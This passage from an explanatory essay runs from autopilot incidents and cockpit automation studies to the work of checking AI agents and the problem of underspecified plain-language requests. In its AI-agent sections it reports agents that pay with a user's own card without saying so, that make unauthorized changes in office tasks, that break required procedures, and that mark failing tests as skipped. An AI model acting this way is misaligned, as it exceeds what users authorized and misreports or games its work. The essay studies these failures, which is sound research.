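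Both autopilots worked by moving the same controls the pilots used, so in theory either crew could have seen the problem early. But a wheel's position is easy to miss. Norman took part in an informal re-enactment of the fuel leak in a NASA flight simulator, and the second officer didn't notice the wheel even though he had read the accident report.

Norman's seven stages help explain why. A person who turns a wheel knows what they just did and looks for its effect. These crews had not made the corrections, so they had no particular reason to look. They also had no drifting needle to alert them, as the operator in Norman's 1986 chapter did, because the autopilot prevented the drift.

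The third case involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed while landing on Cape Cod. The first officer had told the captain they were too low and got no answer. The captain was incapacitated and may already have been dead, but he rarely answered anyway, and he often flew low. He was also the president of the airline and had just hired the first officer. In an earlier United Airlines simulator study, captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach. A quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground, and the other crew member took between 30 seconds and four minutes to realize what had happened and correct it.

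Norman then imagined a captain who hands over the flying to either an autopilot or a first officer. He expected the first officer to remark at some point that he seemed to be correcting more and more, and to wonder why. The captain delegates the same job in both cases but hears about the problem only from the first officer. The comparison is persuasive, but it depends on the colleague, because in Norman's Cape Cod case the captain told his first officer no more than an autopilot would have.

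Norman thought autopilots had an awkward, intermediate level of intelligence. They could take over when everything was routine, but they couldn't handle every abnormality or report sensibly on what they were doing. He wanted designers to make them either more or less intelligent. He wrote that any competent programmer could make an autopilot report unusually large corrections, but nobody knew how to make one that would recognize the next, slightly different problem. Adding alarms would not help either, since cockpits already had too many, each triggered by its own fixed threshold.

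He also had a simple explanation for why feedback was so often missing. An automatic device can work without giving the crew feedback, so a designer whose job is to build one has finished when it works. Reporting to the crew seems secondary until something fails.

In a later essay, Norman summarized his argument as a warning that automation is most dangerous when it is nearly complete, because the people supervising it become complacent. The 1989 paper emphasized feedback much more. The difference matters for design because a better display helps people who are watching for problems but may do little for those who have stopped watching.

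### Losing track of the mode

An airliner's autopilot has many modes, such as holding an altitude or following a programmed route. It sometimes switches modes by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a target altitude, so pilots have to keep track of changes they didn't make.

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, tested how well pilots do this. Twenty airline pilots each flew an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737 simulator. Fourteen had already flown with this kind of automation, for about 1,000 hours on average, and the other six were finishing their training on it.

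Most of the pilots managed the routine tasks. But just before takeoff, the researchers asked them how they would abandon it at 40 knots. Sixteen of the 20 said they would pull back the throttles, reverse the engines and brake, but didn't mention disconnecting the autothrottle, which at that speed would push the throttles forward again. One of the four who did disconnect it didn't know why this was necessary. Only five pilots could name both of the important mode indications that would appear as the aircraft gathered speed.

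Towards the end of the flight, the experimenters cut off the glideslope, a radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway, and its indicator vanished from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at that display. Seven of the 20 also knew no way to get the autopilot out of approach mode, which they might have to do quickly if a controller told them to avoid another aircraft.

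Sarter and Woods blamed both weak feedback and gaps in the pilots' understanding, and thought each made the other worse. A pilot who misunderstands the automation can't correct the mistake from experience if the displays don't clearly show what the automation is doing.

Some of these results came from asking pilots about imagined events, and a pilot who forgets a step in conversation might remember it when the throttles start to move. *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 1995) tested pilots in a simulator instead. Twelve airline pilots flew landing approaches, and during one approach an experimenter triggered the wrong mode, which made the aircraft descend too fast. Ten of the twelve did not detect the error before the aircraft was well off its intended path.

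### Taking a task back

These studies show how easily people lose touch with a machine's work, but they don't compare different kinds of interface. Ballas and colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory made that comparison in 1992. They were interested in cockpits where a computer takes over one of the pilot's tasks when another becomes difficult, and later hands it back. They used the term "automation deficit" for the drop in performance just after the person resumes the task.

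They expected direct manipulation to reduce this deficit. If the display was close to how pilots thought about the task and let them act on the objects in it, pilots should find it easier to follow the computer's work and then take over.

Twenty members of the laboratory's staff, two of them licensed pilots, did two tasks on one screen. In one window they used a joystick to keep a gunsight on a moving enemy aircraft. In the other they classified approaching fighters, other aircraft and missile sites as hostile or neutral. Each target started black and changed colour as it came closer. Red meant the computer had classified it as hostile and blue meant it had classified it as neutral, and the person only had to confirm this. Amber meant the person had to decide by a rule. For example, a fighter that stayed on a constant bearing was hostile, and one bearing away was neutral.

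Whenever the gunsight task became hard, the computer took over the judgements. It gave them back when the gunsight task became easier.

Each person used one of four interfaces, which combined two displays with two ways of responding:

| | Radar-like picture (short semantic distance) | Table of targets (long semantic distance) |
|---|---|---|
| **Touchscreen (direct engagement)** | Touch a moving symbol, then a strip marked "hostile" or "neutral" | Touch a row of the table, then one of the same strips |
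| **Keypad (indirect engagement)** | Watch the symbols, then type a code for hostile or neutral and the target's number | Read the table, then type the same code and number |

The picture with a touchscreen was the direct manipulation interface, the table with a keypad was the command language interface, and the other two combinations were hybrids. The picture showed where everything was and how it was moving, while the table gave only the fact that mattered for each decision, such as an aircraft's speed. Both displays updated continuously.

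Ballas and colleagues measured the deficit by comparing how long people took to make their first decision after resuming the task with how long they took to make their seventh, about a minute later. People who used direct manipulation made the first decision as quickly as the seventh, so they had virtually no deficit. People who used either hybrid were clearly slower on the first decision. People who used the command language were slow on both.

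The command language result shows a weakness in the measure. Someone who takes four seconds each on the first and seventh decisions has no deficit, but has not resumed the task well. The deficit therefore means little without the decision times.

The researchers retested twelve of the people four months later, and the deficit differed significantly between interfaces, F(3,8) = 11.9. F compares the differences between groups with the differences among people in the same group. If the interface made no difference, F would be near 1, and a value this high would occur in fewer than two in a thousand experiments. The first test, with all twenty people, gave similar results. But the retest split twelve people among four interfaces, an average of only three each, so one unusually slow person could have greatly changed a group's result.

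Participants' reports suggest how the picture helped. They rated their experience on 24 scales, and the interfaces differed significantly on five, compared with about one expected by chance. Those who had the picture felt more aware of the situation when they resumed the task and better able to anticipate the change. Activity always picked up just before the computer handed back the task. Only the people watching the picture noticed this, although the table showed the same events at the same moments.

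Anticipation can't be the whole explanation, because people who had the picture and a keypad still showed a deficit.

### Results that did not fit

Ballas and colleagues found no significant difference in speed or accuracy between the four interfaces across all decisions combined. The advantage of direct manipulation was brief because people with the other three interfaces caught up when targets needed attention less often. Averaging over the whole session hid this advantage, though a second or two may matter a great deal in combat.

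The better display also depended on the decision. The deficit was larger with the table for amber targets, which people had to classify themselves, and larger with the picture for red and blue targets, where they only had to confirm a judgement. Ballas and colleagues suggested that someone confirming a judgement needs only the colour and doesn't benefit from seeing everything else about the target. They admitted that neither they nor the theory had predicted this.

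The theory can explain it afterwards, because the display with the shorter semantic distance may change with the decision, as it did with the level meter and the rate dial. But if so, the researchers should not have described the picture as having a short distance for the whole task. In an earlier study they cited, Reising and Hartsock gave pilots a diagram of the cockpit that showed which controls to use in an emergency. The diagram didn't improve the pilots' performance, but a checklist of the steps did.

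The touchscreen caused a different problem. Just after people took the judgements back from the automation, those with a touchscreen did worse at the gunsight task than those with a keypad, even though they had been doing it all along. Pointing at a target is a kind of tracking, and it seems to have interfered with the tracking they did with the joystick. Ballas and colleagues warned that two direct manipulation interfaces used at once could compete for the same attention.

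Finally, the effects were not additive. If short distance and direct engagement each removed part of the deficit, people who had neither should have had a deficit about as large as those of the two hybrids combined, but they did not. This is partly due to the weakness in the measure, since people with the command language were still slow a minute later. Ballas and colleagues concluded that distance and engagement were not independent, and pointed out that Hutchins and colleagues had made short distances a requirement for direct engagement. Taken strictly, this requirement means that the table with a touchscreen could not have provided direct engagement.

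Ballas and colleagues complained that "distance" and "engagement" were hard to define in a way that lets someone build or measure them. They had designed four interfaces to differ in both, but they couldn't tell how much of either they had produced. Any interface that lets people do a task, including their command language, must bridge both gulfs to some extent. The theory also didn't help with many design details, such as whether to put the two windows side by side or one above the other. That choice affected how easily people could use a different hand for each task.

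The touchscreen and the keypad also differed in articulatory distance, because touching a target and typing its number are different physical ways of expressing the same choice. The researchers had proposed to study articulatory distance separately, but their experiment can't distinguish its effect from that of engagement.

They still thought the theory had done impressively well, because they had made a specific prediction about a complicated situation and it had come true. This is fair for direct manipulation as a whole, but the experiment gives much weaker support for dividing its benefits between distance and engagement.

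### From distances to steps

David Kieras and David Meyer, at the University of Michigan, worked with Ballas on a more precise alternative. In *Towards demystification of direct manipulation* (2001), they argued that direct manipulation involves so many interacting psychological mechanisms that people can't reliably predict by intuition how well an interface will perform. They set out to chart the gulf of execution with cognitive modelling, and modelled people doing the 1992 task with two interfaces that differed in how far they supported direct manipulation.

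They used EPIC, a program that simulates a person at work, which Kieras, Meyer and colleagues (1999) describe in *Modern Computational Perspectives on Executive Mental Processes and Cognitive Control*. The simulated person has senses, hands, a working memory and a set of if-then rules for the task. About every 50 milliseconds, the program compares all the rules with the contents of memory and carries out every rule that applies. Under one rule for judging targets, roughly, if the goal is to designate a target, the target is red, the eyes are free for this task and the hand is free, the simulated person touches the target with the left index finger. Many rules can apply at once, but the eyes and hands have limited capacity, so some actions have to wait.

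A model of this kind replaces distance with a series of steps that each take time. Someone using the picture and keypad has to notice a change of colour, look at the symbol, decide what it is, read its number and press two keys. Someone using the touchscreen doesn't need the number but has to aim a finger at a moving symbol. Either method might be faster, depending on how the steps overlap with each other and with the gunsight task. The modeller can calculate the difference between them in milliseconds.

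The calculation depends on the strategy people use, which a designer usually can't know in advance. Kieras (2001), in *Computational Modeling of Multimodal I/O in Simulated Cockpits*, described building two versions of the model, one using the fastest possible strategy and the other a plain strategy with no shortcuts. The modeller expects real people to fall between them. The design should work with ordinary training if even the slow version is fast enough, but no amount of training will be enough if even the fast version is too slow.

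Kieras also used the models to propose an explanation for automation deficit. With the picture and keypad, people had taken 1,312 milliseconds longer to begin responding to the first event after resuming the task than to a matching event later. In this account, the delay comes from catching up. People ignore that window while the computer judges the targets, so several targets may need attention when they get the task back. They have to look for the most urgent one and may start with the wrong one.

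If this is right, the deficit should disappear when there is nothing to catch up on. Ballas's group tested this with a new sequence of events in which only one target needed attention, some time after people had resumed the task. There was no deficit, as the existing models had predicted when the researchers ran them on the new sequence. A correct prediction is better evidence than an explanation fitted to known results. It also suggests that the deficit in the 1992 experiment came from a backlog rather than from people becoming rusty.

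The researchers then tried to help people find the right target by playing a sound through headphones that seemed to come from its position. The models predicted that if people used the sound to choose a target, the deficit would shrink drastically and later decisions would be no faster. Instead, all the decisions improved slightly. The models could reproduce this if the sound only triggered a reflex eye movement. Kieras acknowledged that delays had kept the team from collecting complete data on sound, so this result is less certain than the one about workload.

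The explanation of the deficit is mostly about evaluation, since people lost time finding out what needed doing, although the 2001 paper's subtitle mentions only the gulf of execution. The models also cover only part of that gulf. A modeller gives the simulated person rules in advance that specify which action will carry out each intention, so the models leave out the step Norman's letter writer found hard, which was working out what action to take.

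The task was also easier to supervise than most real automation. A change of colour marked every event that needed a decision, and the computer always gave the correct answer while it was in control. The crew of the 747 had no such signal when their engine began to lose power. The experiments therefore measured how quickly people could catch up with a machine, but not whether they would notice its mistakes.

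## What changes in each gulf when an AI agent does the work?

An AI agent chooses its own method and can get the answer wrong, unlike the computer in the cockpit experiments. A typical task is using a listings site to find the cheapest apartment in Detroit for a student. This example comes from *HANSEL* (2026), a study of how people check the work of agents that use websites.

### One search, done twice

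A student could do this search or hand it to an agent. The table describes both versions at each of Norman's seven stages, using his 2013 names for them.

| Stage | Searching personally | Delegating the search |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Find a cheap place to live | Find a cheap place to live |
| Plan | Use the listings site and start with the lowest rents | The student decides to use an agent, and the agent chooses how to search |
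| Specify | Work out which filters to set | The student works out what to ask for, and the agent works out which filters to set |
| Perform | Set the filters and open some listings | The student types a sentence, and the agent does the clicking |
| Perceive | See the listings change | The agent reads the listings, and the student reads its answer |
| Interpret | Notice that a low rent is for one room in a shared apartment | The agent works out what each rent covers, and the student accepts this or looks for themselves |
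| Compare | Decide whether anything will do, or search again | The agent stops when it has an answer, and the student decides whether the answer will do |

Only the goal stays entirely with the student. The other six stages now happen between the student and the agent, and again, usually many times, between the agent and the website. *Designing for Human-Agent Interaction*, a 1998 article in *AI Magazine*, had already used an earlier version of Norman's model of these stages to organize research on agents.

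The gulf of execution narrows in one respect, because the agent translates the request into the site's filters and the student doesn't have to know what they are or where to find them. But "for a student" might mean housing that only students can rent, an apartment near a university or a low rent. A student searching by hand decides which they want by choosing which listings to open, while one who delegates has to specify it in the request or accept the agent's guess. It can be difficult to picture what to ask for, a problem some researchers call the gulf of envisioning.

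The gulf of evaluation gets wider, because the student has to judge a search they didn't make. Suppose the agent reports that the cheapest apartment is $600 a month. The student can open the listing and confirm the rent, but the listing doesn't show that every other apartment costs more. To judge that, the student needs to know where the agent looked and what it ignored. A student who had done the search would already know some of this, for example that they had skipped all the listings without photographs.

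Searching by hand also gives the student feedback at every step. If they filter for two bedrooms by mistake, the next screen will probably look wrong and they can fix it in seconds. An agent that makes the same mistake may carry it through the rest of the search, and its answer will look much like a good one. Unlike the owner of Norman's refrigerator, who could forget what they had changed before they saw the result, a student who delegates never knew what the agent did.

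Delegating also gives the student fewer chances to change the goal. While browsing, the student might notice that the $600 apartment is an hour from campus by bus and that $640 would get one within walking distance. They might then decide they want a cheap apartment near campus rather than the cheapest one, much as Kirsh discovered what he wanted from his picture by trying out filters. An agent asked to find the cheapest apartment would return the $600 one.

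If each search takes ten seconds, the student can try several requests and learn from the answers, but if each takes half an hour, it makes sense to think harder about the first request. People thought harder about their moves in the same way when O'Hara and Payne made the 8-puzzle slower to operate. The agent might also look through hundreds of listings that the student would never have the patience to open, so the student may end up with a better apartment even without seeing any of the search.

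### The result, the path and the side effects

Someone checking an agent's work has to judge the result, the path, and the side effects. The result is what the user asked for, in this case an apartment. The path is how the agent arrived at it. Side effects are changes the agent made that the user didn't ask for, such as opening an account in the student's name or sending a landlord the student's phone number.

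Long and Chilton (2026), in *SPEAR*, imagine a user who asks an agent to book a flight to a conference. The company's payment account has expired, so the agent pays with the user's own card, saved on the booking page, and reports only that the flight is booked. The booking is fine, but the user doesn't know they paid for it themselves.

An agent can also carry out its work well and still fail to complete the task. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe software that gives agents two scores, based largely on screenshots of their work. The outcome score is pass or fail, depending on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The process score is the share of available points the agent earned for carrying out each part of the task. An agent that finds the right product but can't add it to the basket without a login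 gets full marks for process and fails on outcome.

The researchers added a separate search for side effects, because nobody can list in advance all the ways a task might go wrong. They assumed that most users would forgive an agent for rounding $5.95 to $6 but not for buying a warranty they didn't want.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often agents meet the user's goal but also do something they shouldn't. It tested eleven models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task had a list of changes the user had authorized, and any other change except routine bookkeeping counted as a violation. In one task, the user asked for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and an agent could commit a violation by also commenting on a related internal ticket.

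Of the runs counted as meeting the user's goal, 12.8 per cent included an unauthorized change. This figure includes runs on 45 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as a request to forward an email when two emails fitted the description. The right response was to ask a question, so these tasks had no goal to check and every run on them counted as a success. On the other 156 tasks, the figure was 4.1 per cent.

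DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 each met the goal in about 88 per cent of runs, but DeepSeek made unauthorized changes in 23.9 per cent of its runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5 per cent. A user who knew only the success rates would have had no reason to prefer either. Newer models may do better than both. The researchers counted changes without measuring harm, so a stray comment on a ticket counted the same as an email to the wrong company.

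The reason to care about an agent's path is less obvious when it led to the right result without side effects. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for a run that ends in the right state after the agent has broken a rule it was supposed to follow. Such runs can be very common. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, that had perfect scores on a test of outcomes, and found at least one breach of procedure in 48. Some breaches were minor. In eleven instances, the agent did arithmetic itself instead of using the calculator its instructions required, and in the example the paper gives, $248 plus $259, it got the sum right.

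Few users would mind about the calculator. The path matters more when it affects whether users should believe the result, as with the cheapest apartment. In one complaint that Mittal and colleagues collected, a user asked an agent to make some failing software tests pass, and it marked them to be skipped. The path also matters when users have their own rules about method, such as whose card to use.

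People can like a result and still object to what the agent did. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students do five tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer. When the task was to plan a two-day schedule, the students rated the agent's success at 4.3 out of 5 on average, but eight were surprised that it had also saved a file.

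In another task, the agent drafted and sent an email to a professor. All 20 students said the riskiest part was that it had sent the email without asking them to confirm. The researchers call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning regret that the agent did something the user wouldn't have authorized. The email doesn't fit that definition very well, because sending it was part of the task. One student acknowledged having told the agent to send it but still thought a person should have reviewed it first, so apparently people don't always mean a request as final permission.

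On average, the students rated their wish for the agent to ask before acting at 4.65 out of 5 for the email. They rated it only 2.40 when the agent identified which file to hand in for a grade, although the researchers had designed that task to have the highest stakes. The rating was probably lower because the students could still look at the file before submitting it.

*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* found a similar contrast in Reddit posts about OpenClaw. The agent had supported what users cared about in 67.7 per cent of posts about how well it did a task, 34.7 per cent of posts about the time, money or other resources it used, and 10.7 per cent of posts about risk. Part of this gap comes from the categories themselves, since people who bring up a risk are usually complaining about it.

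### Is there a third gulf?

In *Interactive AI Alignment* (2025), Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues proposed replacing Norman's two gulfs with three. Most examples in the paper, first posted in 2023, are programs that generate images or code. They argued that users of older software choose operations, such as deleting a word, while users of AI describe an outcome and leave the operations to the system. Their running example is a request for a to-do list app.

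| Part of the problem | What the user and the AI have to settle | Example | Norman's nearest gulf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | What outcome the user wants | The AI replies that it will write the app in JavaScript and let people add and delete items | Execution |
| Process | How the AI will produce it | The AI describes the coding style and the ready-made code it will use | Mostly execution, partly evaluation |
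| Evaluation | Whether the outcome is right | The user runs the app in a safe test environment | Evaluation |

Terry and colleagues added a separate gulf for process because an AI may work quite differently from a person. An image generator, for example, starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a picture.

Users can sometimes control a process without understanding it by working with a stand-in, which Terry and colleagues call a surrogate process. In one system they describe, a user types a request about a spreadsheet, and the system writes code to carry it out, then translates the code into plain steps. The user can edit the steps, and the system writes new code from the edited version. People who tried the system found the steps useful for understanding the code and finding mistakes in it.

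They didn't think the user and the AI should settle everything in advance. When a wrong attempt has almost no consequences, it can be quicker to let the AI try and then correct it. They recommended confirming the task first if the actions are expensive, unsafe or impossible to undo, which would include the email to the professor.

Asking about process separately is useful, but process is probably not a third gulf in Norman's sense. A student searching for an apartment who doesn't want the agent to contact landlords has a goal about the process. Expressing that goal is part of the gulf of execution, and finding out whether the agent complied is part of the gulf of evaluation. Terry and colleagues come close to this view, since they draw the process gulf across both of Norman's. Delegation mainly adds goals that people rarely have to put into words when they do the work themselves.

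Side effects also don't clearly fit into any of the three parts. A student could approve the agent's plan for the search, check the apartment it found, and still not discover that it had sent the student's phone number to someone.

Long and Chilton kept the three parts and added two about repeated use: what an agent should carry over from earlier tasks, and how users adjust their trust and habits. In one of their examples, a user lets an agent pay with a personal card just once because the company's account is unavailable. The agent keeps proposing the card and the user keeps accepting, until the user routinely pays the company's bills and claims the money back.

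Terry and colleagues supported their division by describing existing systems rather than by experiment. They also claimed, more boldly, that all three gulfs may be impossible to close completely for sufficiently advanced AI. For evaluation, their example was a computer-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees worked on the proof for four years and couldn't certify it, but in 2014 a team completed a version that a computer could check. Terry and colleagues rightly treated understanding the proof as a harder goal than verifying it, and the new version doesn't help anyone understand it. But it does show that people can sometimes check work they can't follow.

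### What Norman expected of agents

In *How Might People Interact with Agents* (1994), Norman thought the main difficulties with agents would be social rather than technical, and he was especially concerned that people should feel in control. He wanted them to be able to find out what an agent had done, trace the sequence of its actions and undo any they thought unwarranted. He wanted agents to get explicit permission before doing anything expensive. He admitted that nobody yet knew how to provide all this.

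He expected people to want a full account of an agent's actions at first and to find it annoying once they trusted the agent. But he suspected they would always want it available, just as many people like to check their bank records although they seldom find an error. Unlike bank customers, who can usually remember what they bought, someone reading the record of an agent's work has no memory of their own to compare it with.

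Norman was also pessimistic about giving agents instructions. Designers were trying out simple programming languages and agents that learned by watching the user, but none satisfied him. Even professional programmers found it hard to program tasks such as scheduling, which depend on events the agent doesn't control. An agent that accepts ordinary sentences removes the need for a programming language, but coordinating the task is still difficult.

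The students' objection to the unreviewed email fits his concern with control well. But people can feel in control without knowing what is happening. The crew of the China Airlines 747 had little reason to doubt that they were in control until the autopilot reached the limit of what it could correct.

### When is delegating worth it?

A simple formula can show how the costs of delegating and checking depend on each other. It is only an illustration, which none of these researchers proposed, and the numbers are invented. All costs are in minutes. Doing a task personally costs *t*. Delegating it costs, on average:

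s + c + e[d·r + (1 − d)·L]

Here *s* is the time to state the task and *c* is the time to check the result. The agent makes an error with probability *e*. The user catches it with probability *d* and spends *r* repairing it, or misses it and loses *L*.

Suppose the apartment search takes 20 minutes by hand and 2 minutes to describe to an agent, which gets it wrong one time in five. An error takes 10 minutes to repair, but missing one costs an hour, perhaps for a visit to an unsuitable apartment. A careful check takes 5 minutes and catches half the errors, while a glance takes 1 minute and catches a tenth. The average cost of delegating is then the same either way:

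- Careful check: 2 + 5 + 0.2 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 60) = 14
- Glance: 2 + 1 + 0.2 × (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 60) = 14

Changing the error rate or the loss changes which option is best:

| Case | Delegate and check carefully | Delegate and glance | Do it personally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate 0.2, loss 60 minutes | 14 | 14 | 20 |
| Error rate 0.05, loss 60 minutes | 8.75 | 5.75 | 20 |
| Error rate 0.2, loss 300 minutes | 38 | 57.2 | 20 |

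The careful check takes 4 minutes longer than the glance and raises the chance of catching an error by 40 percentage points. Catching an error saves 50 minutes, because repairing it takes that much less time than dealing with it after missing it. If *e* is the probability that the agent is wrong, the extra checking saves an average of 0.4 × 50 × *e*, or 20*e*, minutes. That is more than the 4 minutes it takes only if the agent is wrong more than one time in five. With a more reliable agent, a glance is the better choice. But if a missed error loses the student more than two hours and the agent is wrong one time in five, the student should do the search personally.

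These conclusions depend on several assumptions. The formula assumes that the student makes no mistakes when searching personally. If they had a 6 per cent chance of making a mistake that cost them 300 minutes, searching would also cost 38 minutes on average, no less than delegating with a careful check. The formula also assumes that:

- waiting for the agent costs nothing
- users never see an error where there isn't one
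- repairs always work
- people care only about the average cost, although many would pay to avoid a small chance of a disaster.

It also treats the quantities as independent, but a more careful request might prevent some errors, and people may check less carefully as an agent becomes more reliable, as Norman feared they would with nearly complete automation. Side effects count as errors too, but someone who checks only the apartment won't catch them.

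The least realistic assumption may be that the user knows the agent's error rate. A user who glances at the work of an agent that is wrong one time in five will catch an error in 2 per cent of tasks. A user who carefully checks the work of an agent that is wrong one time in twenty will catch an error in 2.5 per cent. Judging by the errors they catch, these users would think their agents about equally reliable, although the first is wrong four times as often. Experiments that measure what share of errors people catch are therefore important for deciding what to delegate.

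### Fewer clicks, but no clear saving in time

Dizon and colleagues measured some of these drawbacks in an experiment where 73 students did small tasks with or without an AI assistant. The table includes the group that could choose either method.

| Average per task | By hand | Told to rely on the assistant | Free choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 9.99 | 5.71 | 8.05 |
| Seconds | 48.2 | 46.6 | 51.9 |

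The differences in clicks were statistically significant, but those in time were not (p = .772). If the assistant made no difference to speed, gaps at least this large would still appear by chance about three times in four. But with about 24 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a real difference of several seconds in either direction, so the result doesn't prove that the three conditions were equally fast. Dizon and colleagues concluded that speed was no reason to avoid the assistant, which goes a little further than the result allows.

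The students who had the assistant also sent it fewer than 0.4 messages per task on average, so they must have done most tasks by hand. These averages could easily have missed a large effect of delegation on time. Unlike the students who worried about the email, these students used the assistant about as much for deleting records as for reading them, perhaps because nothing in the test application mattered to them.

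The clock for each task stopped as soon as the application or the assistant made the correct system call. The next task then started automatically, so any later checking counted towards that task. The averages include most of this checking, but they don't show how long it took or whether people did any.

Checking was also easier than usual. After the assistant changed something, the application opened a page showing the change. A task ended only when the correct call went through or the student gave up, so a student who accepted a wrong result would have seen that the next task hadn't started. In terms of the formula, a missed error did almost no harm, because the software soon revealed it. The student looking for an apartment in Detroit has no software to confirm that the agent found the cheapest one.

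## Does plain language close the gulf of execution?

With an agent, Norman's letter writer could type "use block paragraphs" without learning that this meant replacing ".pp" with ".sp". They could even type "make this letter look better" and leave the agent to work out how.

Plain language also lets people refer to things by describing them, which is hard to do with direct manipulation. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models narrow the gulf of execution because users only have to express an intention, instead of specifying actions and carrying them out.

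Current models also follow complete instructions well. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave three models written rules about when to act and when to ask the user first, and their accuracy was between 97 and 100 per cent. Plain language nearly closes the gulf for people who know what they want and say all of it, but people often don't know what they want or leave part of it out.

### The gulf of envisioning

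If someone types "Write a toast for Taylor", a language model will write one, but the user may have wanted a warm, five-minute toast for a best friend's retirement party, with a joke and a mention of golf. Subramonyam and colleagues used this example in a paper first posted in 2023 to introduce the gulf of envisioning, the distance between a person's initial intentions and a prompt that anticipates how the model could produce a good result. They divided this gulf into three gaps.

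The capability gap is the difficulty of knowing what to ask the model to do. Someone who wants a two-page text cut to one page has to decide what to keep. A person shortening the text themselves makes these choices along the way, but a person writing a prompt has to make them in advance or leave them to the model. Even familiar tasks can be hard to describe without doing them. For example, people who make sandwiches every day tend to leave out steps when they explain how to make one.

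The instruction gap is the difficulty of knowing how to word a request, since a small change in wording can change the output a great deal. This gap may shrink as models improve, but it had not disappeared by 2026. Pochampally gave ten models the same decisions in five equivalent formats. The format changed how often Claude Opus 4.8 decided to act by only 4.2 percentage points, but it changed how often GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model, did so by 52.5 points.

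The intentionality gap is the user's uncertainty about what to expect from the output. Someone who writes a toast for Taylor plans, drafts and revises it, and by the end has a fair idea of what a good one would be like. If they receive a finished toast instead, they start by evaluating it and may have nothing to compare it with, so they may not be able to tell whether a better one was possible.

Users can narrow these gaps by thinking the task through before writing the prompt, or by reading the first result and asking for changes. Subramonyam and colleagues worried about the second method because people get attached to the first solution they see and make small repairs to it. They cited an early study of artists drawing still lifes, in which those who handled and rearranged the objects more produced more original work. Like Kirsh's experiments with filters, this study suggests that several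 quick drafts may help more than a long, careful prompt, if the user doesn't settle for the first draft.

The gulf of envisioning is a theoretical proposal. Subramonyam and colleagues based it on earlier research into writing and problem solving and applied it to three existing interfaces, but didn't measure any of the gaps. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the main challenges in designing these systems.

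### What one sentence leaves open

One of Pochampally's examples is the instruction "Clean up generated files in my Downloads folder." It sounds clear enough, but it leaves the agent with at least five decisions:

| Decision | Reasonable answers |
|---|---|
| What counts as a generated file? | Only thumbnails and temporary files, or also reports the user exported from another program |
| Where should the agent look? | In the Downloads folder only, or also in the folders inside it |
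| Does age matter? | Include every generated file, or only those the user hasn't opened for a month |
| What does cleaning up mean? | Move the files to the Trash, delete them permanently, or sort them into folders |
| What if the agent is unsure about a file? | Leave it alone, or ask |

These answers combine into 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 48 different jobs. The user would be happy with some and furious about others. Pochampally pointed out that moving a thumbnail to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, is a reasonable way to follow the instruction, but that the same can't be said of permanently deleting it.

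Someone who types the Unix command "rm *.tmp" makes most of these decisions in advance, because the command permanently deletes only the files in the current folder whose names end in ".tmp". The command is harder to learn than the English sentence, but it forces the user to be precise at the start, which plain language does not.

An agent that detects the problem may need clarification or permission from the user. If two files are named "final_report.pdf", the user has to specify which one they mean. Before permanently deleting a file, the agent may need permission even if it has all the information about the file. Pochampally separated these cases because an agent could be good at recognizing only one of them.

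### What people leave out

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected real examples of incomplete requests. For two weeks, three junior researchers used an agent that searches the literature and writes reports. Whenever a report disappointed them, they rewrote the question. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question contained information that the first had lacked. The sample includes only questions that had led to a disappointing report, so these figures don't measure how often people's requests are incomplete in general.

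The researchers most often left out the scope of the question, such as a period, place or population, which was missing in 45 per cent of the 176 cases. They left out a technical term in 37 per cent and a preference about the answer in 33 per cent.

Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three existing tests and gave the edited questions to three research agents. When the researchers removed everything they could, scores fell by 26 to 65 per cent, depending on the agent and the test. One question was about using a drug to treat bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the question didn't mention tonsils, the answer shifted towards bleeding in the lungs, and its score halved.

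The agents had answered the questions they received, so a low score was not necessarily their fault. But a user could easily have missed the problem, because the cited sources supported the answers about as often as before. Checking the citations would not have revealed that the report answered a different question.

People who use their own words may get worse answers if they don't know the technical terms an expert would use, even though the agent accepts ordinary English. When Wen and colleagues replaced technical terms with general ones, scores fell on average. In one example, replacing the name of a species with "a fungus" cut the score from 0.75 to 0.25, though another answer improved when the technical terms were removed from its question.

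Requests for action omit a different kind of information. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 48 computer tasks with complete instructions, then made versions in which the goal, the background information or the limits on what the agent could do were vague or missing. They ran five models on each version, using four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), for a total of 20,160 runs.

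| Instructions | Finished the task | Finished it within the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Background missing | 21.0% | 19.4% |
| Limits missing | 77.5% | 0.0% |

Huang and colleagues judged every version by the original limits, such as which private data the agent could open. An agent can't be expected to obey a rule it never received, so the zero is weak evidence of how careful the agents were. A missing limit would be harder for the user to notice than a missing goal. Without the goal, the work usually doesn't get done, which gives the user a reason to look at the request again. But the agent finishes the task about as often when a limit is left out, and the user may never find out that the agent broke it.

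### Saying it back

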